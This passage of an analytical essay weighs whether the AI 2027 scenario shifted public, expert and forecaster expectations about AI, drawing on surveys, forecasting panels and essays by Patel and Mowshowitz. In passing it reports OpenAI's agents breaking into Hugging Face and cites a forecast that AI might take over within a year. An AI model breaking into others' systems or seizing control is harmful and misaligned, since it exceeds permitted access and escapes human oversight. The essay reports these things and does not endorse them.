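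Short material can also produce large reported effects. Wilson ran a pilot with 100 people who spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. However, people who are asked whether their views have changed may give the answer they think the researcher wants. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies public awareness, used a better measure when it tested news items and videos, having people rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after. Researchers could do the same with AI 2027.

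The date in AI 2027's title may affect readers' expectations less than the scenario's critics and defenders suppose. In March 2024, Anil Menon and colleagues gave Americans a short text in which experts predicted that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced, where Menon is a professor, people who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was distant. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". However, the result may not apply to AI 2027, which is a longer narrative with characters, memos and a vote.

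A story may make a risk feel closer than a date alone can. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two studies in which people used an AI tool to imagine themselves living through the consequences of a long-term policy risk. The tool supplied the structure and physical detail, and the participants supplied the emotion. The risk came to feel closer, even to people with unfavourable attitudes to AI. One of the studies used a fixed wait of 14 months, which helped participants picture the consequence but also "gave participants a specific claim to reject". The year 2027 may have had both effects on the scenario's readers. The comparison is limited, because participants wrote themselves into these stories, whereas AI 2027 is about companies and officials and, as Saffron Huang complained, gives the reader nothing to do.

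### Forecasters and experts

Expert forecasts were already moving earlier when AI 2027 came out. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power had moved earlier over about five years. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast in one large survey of AI researchers for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

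Forecasters on Metaculus had moved further, as Alexander pointed out at the launch. Fors Connolly and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI was 2031 in early 2025, so forecasters had moved most of the way to the scenario's dates before it was published. A sudden jump in forecasts in the days after 3 April would be better evidence of influence than another year of the same trend, but nobody seems to have reported one.

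The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares estimates the same panel gave in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale from Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments. Among members of the public, it changed by only 0.07.

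The first round took place after AI 2027 was published, so these figures cannot show its immediate effect, but the differences between the groups are still informative. The public's expectations barely changed between the two rounds, even though the film was aimed at a broad audience and got most of its views in that period. The experts and superforecasters had more reason to follow the plentiful technical evidence. For example, a few days before the second round closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of just over three hours with 80% success, which was close to what the panel had expected from the best model at the end of the year.

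The panel also did not adopt the scenario's dates. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on almost all non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. But a difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole 20-year gap.

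In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026, a period that began around the time AI 2027 came out. He found that superforecasters and the general public had badly underestimated progress, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

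In 2026, the AI 2027 team judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in their scenario. Anyone who had treated the scenario as a forecast would therefore have expected slightly too much progress. Most people expected too little, so they had evidently not adopted its pace, though they might have expected even less without it. Todd also expected too little, even though he had argued in March 2025, a month before the scenario was published, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

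Surveys of officials are even less able to show a change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a single survey, conducted from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs the institute's work on AI security policy, warned readers to keep the timing in mind, because the survey began just after the release of Mythos and ended just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili added that a lot had happened since it closed.

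### People who explain why they changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel's views are unusually well documented. He interviewed two of the authors on launch day and published his reasons for doubt two months later, on 2 June 2025. Six months after that, he still described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*).

On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He said his view had changed in the previous three months and gave AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. Models could barely solve any high school competition problems in 2024, but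 by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

He also cited evidence from inside the companies. After three months at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic itself reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

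When AI 2027 launched, Patel objected that models did not connect known facts to make discoveries, and hearing its authors argue for the scenario was not enough to persuade him. Eighteen months later, models had produced hundreds of important results in mathematics, which refuted his objection.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, still had a part in the essay, and Patel thanked him for working on significant parts of the writing and research. The essay's central argument is that automating AI research will fit many years of progress into one, and the scenario's plot relies on the same mechanism. Somebody who had never thought about that mechanism might have taken the new proofs as news about mathematics only. AI 2027 may have helped Patel see why they mattered for AI research, but he was already debating intelligence explosions when he prepared for the interview, so he might have reached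 the same conclusion without it. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he had spent a year and a half arguing that the models' poor ability to learn made them less productive.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote that many others also revised their dates that month because of METR's report on Anthropic. He discussed new predictions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz was impatient with people who were only now revising, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Many of these people must have known AI 2027 for a year and a half, but it seems to have taken an outside organisation's measurements to persuade them.

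Accounts that favour the scenario are vaguer. 80,000 Hours reported that someone who interviews important people had called AI 2027 "the one thing that cut through". Two people in an online workspace for AI safety researchers said they would recommend 80,000 Hours' film about the scenario to a friend who would read or watch only one thing about AI risk. These remarks suggest that the scenario holds people's attention, but they come from a list of compliments that the film's makers collected, and nobody in it describes changing their mind. Douthat was more specific about his own reaction, but his dark thoughts lasted only about two hours.

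### Other causes

AI 2027 was also one of many public predictions and warnings about powerful AI. A month before the scenario came out, Anthropic had predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. A year after the scenario, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign, partly through paid social media content, to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, had appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in a trailer, viewed 5.8 million times, for the documentary *The AI Doc*. Someone who saw all this, and perhaps read Shumer's essay in February, could not easily say how much of their worry came from AI 2027.

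The possible causes differ in how directly anyone has connected them with a change of mind:

| Possible cause | When | Best evidence that it changed expectations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the models that followed | From late 2022 | The largest rise in Pew's series comes between 2022 and 2023 |
| Company leaders' forecasts | Before and after AI 2027 | Little direct evidence, though they proved close to events |
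| AI 2027 | April 2025 onwards | Second-hand remarks, and a co-author's help with Patel's essay |
| Other books, films and campaigns | 2025–26 | The survey at Harvard, for one book |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The White House changed course within weeks |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Senators cited it when they proposed new laws |
| Results in mathematics | 2026 | Patel gives them as a major reason |
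| METR's report on Anthropic | November 2026 | Mowshowitz says many people revised their dates because of it |

There is better evidence for the influence of later events than for that of AI 2027, partly because those events are recent and easy to name. People are worse at remembering where they first encountered an idea. Someone who read AI 2027 in 2025 and was unmoved by it may have taken the Hugging Face attack more seriously because the scenario had made it easier to imagine what could come next, and would still give the attack as the reason for changing their mind. Published explanations therefore probably understate the scenario's influence, but there is no way to tell by how much, and the claim that AI 2027 contributed to every later change of mind is impossible to disprove.

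### Did it change the terms of the debate?

There is better support for the narrower claim that AI 2027 gave people a common story and vocabulary, whatever they thought of its dates. When Mowshowitz compared new forecasts in November 2026, he used one of the scenario's four milestones, the superhuman AI researcher. He put the chance of reaching it in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, disagreeing with the AI Futures Project about the odds but accepting its description of the event. He also used the team's term "TED-AI" (top-expert-dominating AI), which is not one of the four milestones.

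Sarma and colleagues call AI 2027 the most detailed public statement of its position, which makes it a natural target for people who disagree with it. Their judgement is not wholly independent, because they thank Kokotajlo, among others, for feedback. AI models also wrote most of the first draft of their report, which the researchers then checked and revised.

Agreeing on what to forecast can make a dispute much clearer. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave different odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought. Both believed that even Erdil's figure of about 20% was high enough to require a serious plan. This is close to what Alexander had hoped for, which was that people would say specifically why they disagreed.

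Much of the shared vocabulary is older, however. Forecasters were writing about intelligence explosions and recursive self-improvement decades before 2025, and the 2026 essays by Patel and Mowshowitz rely heavily on the latter term. The phrase "country of geniuses" at the House hearing in June 2025 came from Anthropic. Most people who use the team's own terms also belong to a fairly small circle who read one another's blogs.

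Researchers could test the claim by counting how often the scenario's distinctive terms, such as "superhuman coder", appear each month in newspapers, hearings and research papers. They would have to start well before April 2025, leave out the authors' own writing, and compare the results with those for an older term such as "intelligence explosion", which would also become more common as interest in AI grew. They would also need to count "automated coder", since the team changed its first milestone in December 2025. If writers who never mention AI 2027 began to use these terms with the same definitions, the scenario would have changed how people discuss AI. If the terms appeared only in articles about the scenario, it would have become a topic of discussion without changing how people discuss AI.
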